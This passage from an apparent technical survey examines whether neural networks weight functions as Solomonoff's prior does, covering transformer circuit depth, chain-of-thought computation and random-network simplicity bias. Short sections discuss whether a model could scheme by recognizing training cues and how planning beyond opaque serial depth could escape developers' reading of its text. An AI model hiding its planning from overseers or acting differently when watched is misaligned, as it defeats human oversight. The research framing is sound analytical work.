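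The universal predictor now averages over random programs that can read q. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant that depends only on the underlying machine,

extra loss compared with predictor p ≤ information about the data in p's code that is not in q

The right-hand side is the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on these data if it could also read p. A predictor with next year's football results in its code could therefore beat the universal predictor by a wide margin. A long string of irrelevant random bits in its code would give it no advantage, although a bound based on code length would allow for one. They also prove that no short program can create useful information that isn't already available. They conclude that no predictor we could realistically write would do much better than theirs.

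Musat calls the proposal a possible solution, and it seems a good one for prediction because it replaces an arbitrary choice of language with a fact about what the learner can use. It helps less with ranking goals. Suppose q holds a million items, including interpreters between A and B in both directions. The address of an item then takes about 20 bits, so the gap between the robot's goals on B could be anywhere from −20 to +60 bits. This range is much narrower than −380 to +420, but the ranking could still reverse. The theorem also, like Solomonoff's guarantee, limits total loss but not the odds between two goals that have fitted the data equally well.

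The ranking now also depends on q, which differs between learners. For an untrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might reflect common computing operations. For a network that has already had general training, q could include the training data or the weights. "Go north" would then be simpler for a network that had learned compass directions from maps than for one that had never encountered them.

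### Whether an architecture is a reference machine

Predicting learned goals from program lengths requires measuring those lengths on the machine that training uses. The natural candidate for that machine is the network's architecture (the fixed arrangement of its layers and connections), with the weights as the program.

The proof puts an interpreter in front of a program. For the proof to apply to a network, some fixed group of weights would have to serve as the interpreter. Setting those weights correctly would make the network imitate another machine and leave the remaining weights free to hold that machine's program. The group could not grow with the length of the program, or c would no longer be a constant.

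The initial distribution matters too, because 2^-c has to be the probability of getting the interpreter by chance. If an interpreter needs 1,000 weights, each set to a particular one of 16 equally likely values, then c is 4,000 bits. The remaining weights must also behave roughly like coin flips, so that a program's probability halves with each extra bit.

Even an architecture that met these conditions would be one reference machine among many. It might have the equivalent of a built-in compass, which counting the words in an English description of the goal would not reveal. A ranking by length in English or Python would be sure to carry over to the architecture only where the gaps in length exceeded the combined length of the programs needed to translate in both directions.

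The architecture would also have to be universal. Musat notes that neural networks usually aren't, because their depth or memory is limited, but shows that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it applies the same layer repeatedly and its memory can grow. The positions in its context serve as the machine's tape. One neuron marks the current place on the tape, and others store the machine's state. At each step, the network looks up the neighbouring positions and computes the next move. An ordinary transformer can also become universal if it writes intermediate text before it answers.

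However, a universal architecture need not have a universal prior. Musat draws every weight of such a looped network independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with small total weight goes to zero, and these are the networks that Musat's main theorem links to short programs. If that number stays finite, almost no network drawn this way ever produces any output. Musat regards this as only a partial negative result, because the networks in the first case might still give a sensible prior over programs in some other way. Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful that networks have something close to a universal bias, but they too leave open whether a network's parameter space favours all short programs.

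## What a transformer of fixed depth can and cannot compute

Belrose describes a network as a circuit of fixed structure, size and runtime. This is accurate for a transformer as long as it produces just one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In this process, called a forward pass, the input tokens go through each layer once, in order, and the last layer gives a probability to each possible next token. The universal machine that defines K has no comparable limit on its runtime and may run a 300-bit program for a trillion steps before it prints anything.

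### Circuits, depth and TC0

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates connected by wires, with no loops. Each gate computes one bit from input bits or the bits computed by earlier gates, and the last gates produce the output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited hardware.

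The simplest gates are AND, OR and NOT. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. If that number is four, it outputs 1 for 110011 and 0 for 110010.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use families with one circuit for each length n. The class TC0 contains the yes/no problems that a family of threshold circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as n grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

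If a circuit family can use an unrelated circuit for each input length n, circuit n could have the answer to "does the nth program ever halt?" built in, even though no algorithm can work out that answer for every n. Uniform TC0 excludes such families by requiring that a single program, using very little memory, can print the circuit for any n.

### Why a forward pass stays in TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that every yes/no problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass lies in uniform TC0. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that, for an input of n tokens, every internal number has at most c·log2 n bits for some constant c. A number of that size can identify any position in the text, but it can't encode the whole text.

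The proof relies on lookup tables. A function of c·log2 n bits has only 2^(c·log2 n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has three levels and about n^c gates. Any calculation on a few of the transformer's internal numbers can therefore be done in three levels, however complicated its formula is.

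A table of this kind can't handle attention, the operation in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, because n numbers have too many bits. But threshold circuits can add n such numbers, with rounding, in a constant number of levels. Call that number a. A layer then needs 3 levels to score how relevant one position is to another, a levels to add up the scores, 3 to scale each position's contribution, a to add the contributions, and 3 for whatever else happens at each position. Encoding the input takes another 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

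3 + (9 + 2a) · d

The length of the text doesn't appear in this formula. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) narrows the class further, to problems that can be expressed in first-order logic with an added quantifier meaning "for most positions".

Several familiar problems probably lie outside TC0. If uniform TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations in one pass, or decide for every context-free grammar and sentence whether the grammar generates the sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning and the satisfiability of logical formulas. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

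These results concern exact solutions to arbitrarily large problems, so a real transformer might still solve every system of ten equations and most systems of fifty. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential work a real model can do by counting the levels in Google's Gemma 3 models. Each arithmetic operation takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log2 n levels. The upper bound for one forward pass is 4,490 levels in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 levels to the larger figure.

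### Which hypotheses are missing

A transformer's forward pass performs the same operations on every text of a given length, however hard the question, whereas a program can loop until some condition holds.

The number of functions a network can compute is also limited. N weights of b bits each can be set in 2^(Nb) ways, so the network can compute at most 2^(Nb) functions. For a billion 16-bit weights, the limit is 2^16,000,000,000. The universal prior covers infinitely many hypotheses, and the network can compute only finitely many of them. Even for 40-bit inputs, or about three tokens, there are 2^(2^40) yes/no functions. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, a network with a billion such weights can compute fewer than one in 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them.

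The count matters less to the comparison with program priors than it seems to. A program can compute any function that the network computes by storing the weights and simulating the network, so the function's K is at most Nb bits plus the length of a fixed simulator. The network cannot compute functions with a much larger K, but a goal that people can state in a sentence doesn't need 16 billion bits. The more important functions it cannot compute are those with a short program that takes too long to run.

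### Cheap tables and expensive loops

A program that takes a 64-bit number, scrambles it a trillion times by a simple rule, and outputs the first bit might be 300 bits long, because "a trillion" takes few bits to write. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, cite a 1972 theorem by John Savage that a computation of T steps can be converted into a circuit with on the order of T² gates. For this program, that would be about 10^24 gates.

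Sometimes a much smaller circuit exists. If the rule is "add 1", repeating it a trillion times is the same as adding a trillion once. But if the rule scrambles its input well and has no shortcut, a network with a hundred layers cannot carry out the repetitions. It could instead use a lookup table of depth 3, but that would need up to 2^64 AND gates. Any function has a shallow circuit if the circuit can be exponentially large, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues cap circuit size in their definition of depth.

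A program that stores the answers to 992 addition problems in a table needs about 14,200 bits, so the universal prior makes this 300-bit loop about 2^13,900 times as likely as the table. In a circuit, however, the table needs only 992 AND gates and a row of OR gates, and its contents would fit in about 900 weights of 16 bits. A fixed network could easily hold the table but could not run the loop. A limit on size and depth therefore removes some of the shortest programs from the universal prior as well as very long ones, while keeping some programs that are much longer than the short ones it removes.

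Some long computations need far fewer layers than they have steps, though. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. The effect of any stretch of input on the automaton is a small table that gives the final state for each starting state. A network can combine the tables of neighbouring stretches in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which covers a million steps in 20 rounds.

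*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) cites Liu and colleagues, who found that transformers learned shortcuts of this sort, and Delétang and colleagues, who found that transformers generalized well on tasks that an automaton can do and worse on tasks that need more memory. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the output of a universal machine. Transformers often did best on sequences up to the training length, but often did worst on longer ones.

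Young and Witbrock set out to argue that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. Given this evidence, they also propose weaker hypotheses, such as a mixture of finite automata or of Turing machines with limited memory. They suggest that the poor results on long sequences may come from how the tested transformers encoded positions, so the last experiment is weak evidence about transformers in general. But the weaker hypotheses fit the circuit results better, and they would change the ranking of goals. Two goals with equally short descriptions could have very different weights if an automaton can check one and the other requires a long calculation.

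### Tokens as working memory

Proponents of the comparison can reply that nobody uses a language model for just one forward pass. The model adds each new token to its input and runs again, so a result from the last layer can re-enter at the first. A thousand tokens allow a thousand passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is usually called chain of thought.

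Extra tokens have to carry intermediate results to get a transformer past the limits of fixed depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that a constant-depth transformer can compute everything in TC0 if it is given enough meaningless filler tokens. The extra positions act as gates that widen the circuit, but Merrill and Sabharwal's bound on depth still applies.

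With meaningful tokens, a very small transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, build one with a single layer and a single attention head. They start from the Post machine, which stores its data in a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front, changes its state and adds a symbol at the back. In the transformer, the context window (the recent text the model can read) serves as the queue, and each token records a symbol and a state. The attention head fetches the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest. The rest of the layer looks up the machine's rule and writes the next token, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

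The number of weights and their precision stay constant, however long the computation is. Li and Wang prove that with a window of length s, transformers of this kind can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. The method is slow because simulating each step of the Turing machine may require cycling through the whole queue. A second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), reduces the number of tokens per step from about s to s^c, where c can be arbitrarily small if the network has enough heads and layers.

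Such a transformer can imitate a universal machine, so a single setting of the weights can run any program that someone puts in the prompt. There are still at most 2^(Nb) settings, which limits the system's default behavior when the prompt contains no program, but no longer limits which programs it can run.

Looping a block of layers has a similar effect to generating a chain of thought, but without the text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how L passes through the block can replace L generated tokens, so the model does the same computation while writing much less text.

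### What has to grow

Li and Wang's construction keeps the weights constant, but a longer computation may still need a longer context window and a different formula for encoding positions. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that transformers remain Turing complete without any position encoding, so the formula is not needed. The window still has to be long enough to hold the machine's data.

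Cui and colleagues object to calling results of this kind Turing completeness. A single Turing machine handles inputs of every length, but these proofs use a larger window or more precise numbers for larger problems, so they describe a family of models. They argue that a fixed model's power depends mostly on what happens to text that no longer fits in the window. A system that replaces old text with a summary of bounded length has a constant amount of memory, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal.

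| System | What grows with the problem | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Precision, in proportion to log n | Problems in uniform TC0 at most |
| Constant weights with generated tokens | Context window | Whatever a Turing machine can compute in that much memory |
| Fixed model that summarizes old text | Nothing | Problems that need only constant memory |
| Fixed model with a queue of waiting text | The queue, in proportion to the input | Problems that need memory proportional to the input |
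| Fixed model with external memory that it can read and write | The external memory | Any computable function |

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a fixed transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. The sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different value for each number of ones, but the transformer can't tell all these sums apart, because in a long enough text the position codes repeat and small attention weights round to zero. An agent that can call transformers repeatedly and store results in an external memory avoids this limit.

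In one experiment, three language models evaluated 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in one response or worked as an agent that carried out one operation at a time and wrote the result back to memory. At 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. On short expressions they sometimes did no better or did worse, because an error at any step made the final answer wrong. The experiment supports the practical value of outside memory, but 30 operations are far too few to test a theorem about unlimited length.

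Requiring unlimited length is too strict for most purposes. A laptop also has finite memory, but people still find it useful to treat it as a universal machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives finite bounds for transformers much closer to real ones, with ordinary attention and rounded numbers. The required depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, or with the logarithm of the memory if the model can summarize its work as it goes. A common 16-bit number format is precise enough for these constructions up to about 10^38 tokens.

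They also trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. The models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, but models of the same size that kept all their text failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models handled long texts better, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. As Brösamle and Eckstein point out, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, and gradient descent can fail even on parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones in a string is odd.

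### Goals in one pass and over many tokens

Suppose a transformer controls the delivery robot and has to choose each move in one forward pass. To reach a distant door, the robot needs to know which corridors connect to it. Li and Wang cite a result that transformers of constant depth need a number of intermediate tokens at least proportional to the size of the input to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. The robot therefore can't find its way through buildings of every size in one pass, although it might manage small ones or remember routes from training. This limit is the same whether the robot's goal is to reach the green light or to go north, so it doesn't help us predict which goal training will produce.

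Fixed depth matters when one goal takes much more computation to apply than another. "Choose the door that will bring in the most orders next year" is a short instruction, but following it properly requires a long forecast, whereas recognizing a green light takes very little computation. Within a single pass, a network could pursue the first goal only through stored rules of thumb. Step 4 of the argument about learned goals ranks goals by the length of their descriptions and doesn't account for the computation needed to apply them. Accounting for it wouldn't necessarily favour the goal that the developers intended, since an unintended substitute may be the easiest to check.

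Belrose and Pope doubt that deep networks could do the reasoning behind scheming. The circuit results support this doubt if the model has to work out from scratch, in every forward pass, whether it is in training and what it would gain by misbehaving. But a model might only need to recognize a cue and switch to another behaviour, which a shallow circuit can do if the cue is simple. The model could have stored the conclusions of the longer reasoning in its weights. Such a circuit would fit in the network, but training might still be unlikely to produce it.

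Current reasoning models write long chains of thought, and many can use tools and outside memory. Such a model can write a plan, check it against a goal, reject it and try another. If each pass allowed as many as 11,662 sequential operations, generating 10,000 tokens, one per pass, would allow more than 100 million. Fixed depth therefore rules out very few goals for a model that can write at length. A goal with a short description can guide a search far too long for a single pass, provided the model can keep track of the search in its text.

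Fixed depth still limits how much of this search can happen between tokens. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that this depth is closely related to the number of layers in openly available models and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Planning that needs more sequential steps than this depth allows has to pass through the written text, where developers have some chance of noticing it. Sheffield and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't capture whether further training has made the text hard to understand.

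Other architectures could loosen the restriction considerably. DiffusionGemma writes by revising a draft in up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and at roughly 48 times in the worst case if they can't. Sheffield and colleagues expect a large increase in depth from designs that pass internal states from one token to the next without turning them into words. Such a model could search at length for ways to achieve its goal and leave almost none of that search in the text.

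## Random networks on seven-bit Boolean functions

A transformer's depth limits which functions it can compute, but doesn't by itself determine which of them random weights tend to produce. Researchers can measure this tendency in very small networks by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. Much of the evidence that networks have something like Solomonoff's prior comes from such experiments on functions with seven input bits.

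### Drawing weights and counting functions

A Boolean function takes a row of bits and returns one bit. Seven input bits can form 2^7 = 128 rows, and a function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If we list the rows in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111, the outputs form a string of 128 bits that identifies the function. For example, the string for the function that copies its last input bit is 0101…01.

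Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and a single output, which gives 2,001 weights. They drew all the weights at random, ran the network on the 128 rows and recorded the output string, then repeated this with fresh weights up to 10 billion times. A function's share of the draws estimates its probability under the network prior.

If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

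P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 · r)

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest one about 3 × 10^-41, hence their range of 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws reveal little about probabilities below 10^-10, so they measured only the top eight or so orders of magnitude and extrapolated the rest using Zipf's law. If the law holds across the whole range, functions with a probability above 10^-10 account for only about a fifth of all draws.

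Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can express almost all 2^128 functions, so the rare ones are not simply those it can't compute. With four input bits there are only 65,536 functions, so Mingard and colleagues could sample enough to observe the least probable functions directly. Some had probabilities far below the average of 1 in 65,536.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity by hand

Testing whether the common functions are simple requires a measure of simplicity. No program can compute K, so both groups use a measure based on a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch that could not have been copied from earlier in the string, where a copy may run on into the stretch it is producing. For a string of 128 bits, the complexity is

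K_LZ = 7 × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

The factor 7 is log2 128, the number of bits needed to specify a position in the string. The two constant functions are exceptions, with their complexity defined as 7.

For example, the function that copies its sixth input has the string 00110011…. The first word is 0. The next symbol, 0, has already appeared but 01 has not, so the second word is 01. Similarly, 1 has already appeared but 10 has not, so the third word is 10. The remainder, 0110011…, repeats the string from its second symbol onwards, so it forms a single final word. Reading the string backwards also gives four words, so the complexity is 7 × 4 = 28.

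| Function | Outputs on the 128 rows | Words | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 128 zeros | (by definition) | 7 |
| Copy the first input | 64 zeros, then 64 ones | 3 | 21 |
| Copy the last input | 01 repeated | 3 | 21 |
| Copy the sixth input | 0011 repeated | 4 | 28 |
| Return 1 if the last two inputs are equal | 1001 repeated | 4 | 28 |
| Most complex of 100 million random strings | Irregular | About 25 | About 179 |

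The table shows some of the measure's weaknesses. Writing out a 128-bit string takes only 128 bits, so a complexity of 179 is too high. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the measure stretches the top of the scale.

The measure also depends on the order of the rows. The function that copies the first input has a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 21 bits, and the one that copies the sixth has 28. A random network computes each of the seven copying functions with exactly the same probability, because the weights on all seven inputs come from the same distribution. If probability halved with every bit of complexity, copying the first input would be 128 times as likely as copying the sixth.

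A more serious limitation is that the method detects only repetition. A short program could scramble the row number and produce outputs with no visible pattern, and that function would have high Lempel-Ziv complexity despite its low K. Valle Pérez and colleagues have to assume that networks rarely produce such functions. They find some support for this, since no function in their sample had both high probability and high measured complexity.

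Despite these flaws, the measure tracks the network prior well. All the common functions had low complexity, and the highest probability found at a given complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function and with how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. Among functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s in their outputs, 0101…01 was much more common than average, so a preference for outputs that are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1 can't fully explain the pattern.

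Part of the bias can be proved for a single neuron with seven inputs and no constant term. Mingard and colleagues cite their earlier theorem that the number of rows on which such a neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. For example, the neuron outputs 0 on every row only if all seven weights are negative, which has probability 1/128. Only one function outputs 0 on every row, so it has the full 1/128, whereas the same probability is split among the many functions that output 1 on exactly 64 rows.

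### A bound that works in one direction

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a result that two of them, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, had proved with Kamaludin Dingle. It applies to any rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as the map from weights to functions. If we draw the input at random, the probability of an output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(-a·K̃(x) + b)

Here K̃ is an estimate of K, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The map must have a short description compared with its typical outputs, have many more inputs than outputs, be nonlinear, and not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs. A network meets the first condition because a short program can read a list of weights, insert them into the fixed architecture and evaluate every row.

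If we use K itself instead of the estimate, the bound follows from a short coding argument. Given the map's description, we can compute the probability P(x) of each output x and assign x a code of about log2(1/P(x)) bits. So K(x) is at most about log2(1/P(x)) plus the length of the map's description, and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1.

This reasoning isn't specific to neural networks. Dingle, Camargo and Louis found that the bound also described how RNA sequences fold and how a model from financial mathematics prices options. But the bound doesn't imply that a map is biased, since a map that gave every function the same probability, 2^-128, would also satisfy it.

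More importantly for learned goals, this is only an upper bound, so a probable function has to be simple but a simple function can still be improbable. On a universal machine, x also has a probability of at least 2^-K(x), which comes from its shortest program. A network has no such lower bound, so a function with a short program may occupy only a tiny region of the space of weights.

With five input bits, Mingard and colleagues found that the function that returns 1 when its last two inputs are equal never appeared in 100 million draws. Its string is 1001 repeated eight times, which has a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 5 × 4 = 20. The function that copies the fourth input has the same complexity, and its string is 0011 repeated eight times. A network trained on half of the 32 rows could learn the copying function but generalized less well on the equality function. With seven bits and 100 training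 rows, though, networks learned the corresponding equality function, so a low prior probability doesn't make a function unlearnable.

Simple functions that fall far below the bound have a small total probability, because they come from unusually simple settings of the weights, and most settings are not that simple. A random draw therefore usually gives a function whose probability is fairly close to the bound on a logarithmic scale. This supports the general claim that random networks tend to compute simple functions, but it is not enough for the argument about learned goals, which compares particular goals, either of which could be an exception.

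### Weight scale and activation functions

The 2018 experiment left open whether the simplicity bias explains why networks generalize. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several weight distributions, but the bias of their ReLU network barely changed, so they couldn't compare a strong bias with a weak one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of the later work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different activation function, the rule that a neuron applies to its weighted sum. They used tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. Their network had ten layers of 40 neurons. They drew its weights from a bell curve centred on zero and varied the standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

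When σ_w is small, each layer tends to shrink the difference between two rows that differ in one bit, and after enough layers the network treats all rows alike. This is called the ordered regime. A large σ_w gives large weights, which push tanh neurons towards −1 or 1, where a small change in the input can flip a neuron from one extreme to the other. Differences then grow from layer to layer until the two rows look unrelated, which is called the chaotic regime. For very wide networks, Mingard and colleagues prove that as depth and σ_w both go to infinity in this regime, the outputs on the 128 rows become independent coin flips, so every function has probability 2^-128 and the simplicity bias disappears.

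ReLU networks have no chaotic regime of this kind. A ReLU neuron with no constant term doubles its output when its weights double, so doubling every weight in the network multiplies the final output by a positive number. This leaves the output's sign unchanged, and therefore the Boolean function too. Tanh neurons don't scale this way.

At σ_w = 1, the tanh network's prior was nearly identical to that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias toward simple functions was weaker, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Even so, nearly every draw produced a complex function, because there are so many more of them.

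A little algebra shows how sensitive this balance is. Suppose a function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(-αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the total probability of all functions at that complexity is proportional to

2^K · 2^(-αK) = 2^((1-α)K)

If α is 1, the two factors cancel, and a draw is as likely to have a complexity of 130 as of 30. If α is 0.9, a complexity of 130 is 2^10 (1,024) times as likely as 30. Mingard and colleagues found that the distribution was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

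They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no errors on those rows. The remaining rows can have any of 2^64 combinations of outputs, and a learner that chose evenly among these would get half of the remaining rows wrong on average. On simple target functions, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. In another comparison, with 100 training rows, the solutions found in thousands of runs at σ_w = 1 all had a complexity of about 70 or less, while those found at σ_w = 8 all had a complexity of about 70 or more. In both comparisons, the networks differed only in the scale of their initial weights.

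Training data can only partly correct a weak prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the rows fits m random training rows with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. At 10% error and 64 rows, that is about 0.1%. This thousandfold penalty is decisive if the prior gives all complexities equal weight, but it doesn't help much if the prior favours complex functions by a factor of a million. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by this penalty and got a good prediction of how complex the trained networks' functions would be, although this doesn't settle whether gradient descent samples from the prior in general.

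Results on images were similar. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, as expected if both move the network further into the chaotic regime. Depth can also have the opposite effect. Their earlier theorem shows that adding layers to infinitely wide ReLU networks strengthens the bias towards functions whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1.

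A fair defence of the comparison with Solomonoff is that nobody uses σ_w = 8 in practice. Mingard and colleagues call that setting artefactual, and they could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1. Ordinary settings may therefore give α close to 1. They also cite similar evidence for transformers from Bhattamishra and colleagues, who measured complexity by sensitivity to input changes. But the halving then depends on the activation function and weight scale, so researchers have to check it for each kind of network. Networks at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 can be described as "biased towards simple functions", even though the two rarely learn functions of similar complexity.

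### Whether tracking a compressor is enough

Mingard and colleagues see an interesting qualitative similarity between the prior of random networks and the one used in Solomonoff induction. Neither prior rules out any hypothesis, and both give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. The 2023 preprint leaves open whether the links are superficial or deep.

Sterkenburg lists the published paper among works that bring Solomonoff induction into the study of deep learning. He doubts that a prior resembling a compressor's can usefully stand in for Solomonoff's. The small size of the Boolean experiment is a reason to share this doubt. The shortest universal interpreter in the earlier comparison of languages took 232 bits, but a list of 128 one-bit outputs is enough to specify any of these functions. A change of reference machine could therefore shift K by more than the range of complexities in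 the experiment. The results show that functions with repetitive output tables are common, but they can't establish that a function's probability follows its shortest program on a universal machine.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learner gets half of the unseen rows wrong on average across all 2^128 possible targets. A network that does well on repetitive targets must therefore do worse than chance on some others. Sterkenburg stresses that every learner has to assume something, and the experiment identifies one assumption that certain networks make. Their success depends on how often real data satisfy that assumption.

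This assumption seems very useful. Several measures of complexity give similar results, so the bias is unlikely to be an artefact of one compression method, and people usually train networks on highly structured data. A compression theory might therefore predict what networks learn even if it is not universal.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test a theory of this kind on trained networks. They treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels in as few bits as possible, where the message has to include the model used to encode them. For N training examples, the cost to minimize is

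bits to describe the model + N × extra bits per label due to the model's errors

Suppose one rule for classifying images uses colour and takes 200 bits to describe, and another uses shape and takes 1,200 bits. If the shape rule saves a tenth of a bit per image, it gives the shorter total description after 10,000 images. With fewer images, an ideal compressor would use colour even though shape predicts better.

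Marty and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which a digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark all help to predict whether the digit is above or below 5. They report that as the training set grew, networks switched between these features in the same order as the ideal compressor. This is better evidence for the comparison than counts of random functions, because it concerns which of the available cues a trained network uses. If two goals fit the training data equally well, the second term is the same for both, so the theory favours the one with the shorter description.

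Marty and colleagues note, however, that a model's description length in this theory depends on the learning algorithm, which can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about the task. It is therefore not a length on a universal machine. They estimate the length by prequential coding, which adds up a learner's prediction losses as it receives more data. A goal is "short" in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. That could be a good basis for predictions, but it requires testing the network in question.

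### From 128 rows to large models

The Boolean experiments show that a network can have a strong simplicity bias before any training. There is also some evidence that the bias doesn't depend much on network size. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express nearly all functions, adding weights should change their probabilities very little. Mingard and colleagues found that calculations for infinitely wide networks closely matched the behaviour of their small networks.

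Increasing the number of possible inputs is harder, because nobody can list a language model's output on every text, let alone count how often random weights produce the same list. For images, Valle Pérez and colleagues instead compared networks on a fixed sample of 1,000 pictures. In one test, they estimated the probabilities of the labellings from 250 random networks. These probabilities correlated well with a complexity measure based on how many pictures lie close to a boundary between labels. But the test doesn't cover what the networks do on inputs outside the sample, where differences between goals matter most.

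Mingard and colleagues suggest that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes largely from biases that training introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights. A model that acquires a goal late in training also starts from weights that earlier training has already shaped, so the distribution of functions for random weights may be a poor guide to what it learns at that stage.

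A seven-bit function can represent the delivery robot example. The first input bit records whether the door has a green light, the second records whether it is the northernmost door, and an output of 1 means that the robot goes there. The two bits always agree in training, so there are 64 possible training rows and 2^64 functions that fit them all. One of these functions copies the first bit and another copies the second, and they correspond to the robot's two candidate goals. These two functions are equally likely under the network prior, however long their descriptions are in English or in any programming language.

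Changing how the robot encodes its observations would upset this balance. For example, a single neuron might see only these two inputs and have no constant term, with weights drawn from the same bell curve. If both inputs are 0 or 1, it follows the light with probability 1/8 and goes north with the same probability. If a brighter lamp makes the first input 0 or 2 instead, the sectors of the weight plane that produce each behavior change size, and the probabilities become about 17.6% and 7.4%. Following the light is then 2.4 times as likely as going north, although the descriptions of the two goals have not changed.

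## Attempts to prove that networks weight functions as programs do

The argument about learned goals needs a guarantee that a function with a short program takes up a large share of the weight settings. The seven-bit experiments could not establish this lower bound, and several theorists have looked for a proof of it.

### Programs of one fixed length

Belrose asked Hubinger what Solomonoff's prior would look like if all programs had the same length. Lucius Bushnaq, whose slides compared weight settings to programs, starts from such a prior in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). It gives equal probability to all strings of some fixed length, say 10,000 bits. A universal machine runs each string as a program that reads an input and prints the probability that the input's label is 1. The learner averages these forecasts and updates the probability of each program as the true labels arrive.

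This prior does not explicitly favor short programs, but a preference for them follows from the same counting as before. If the shortest program for some forecasting rule has 500 bits, the other 9,500 bits can take any values, so at least 2^-500 of the strings encode the rule. By the inequality behind Solomonoff's guarantee, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the rule by at most 500 bits. The proof makes no assumption about how the inputs are chosen.

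Bushnaq then makes the learner computable by limiting the memory of the machine and stopping every program after a fixed number of steps. The rule that generated the labels may now be too slow to run. But for every program q that runs within the limits,

learner's expected loss ≤ q's expected loss + length of the shortest version of q

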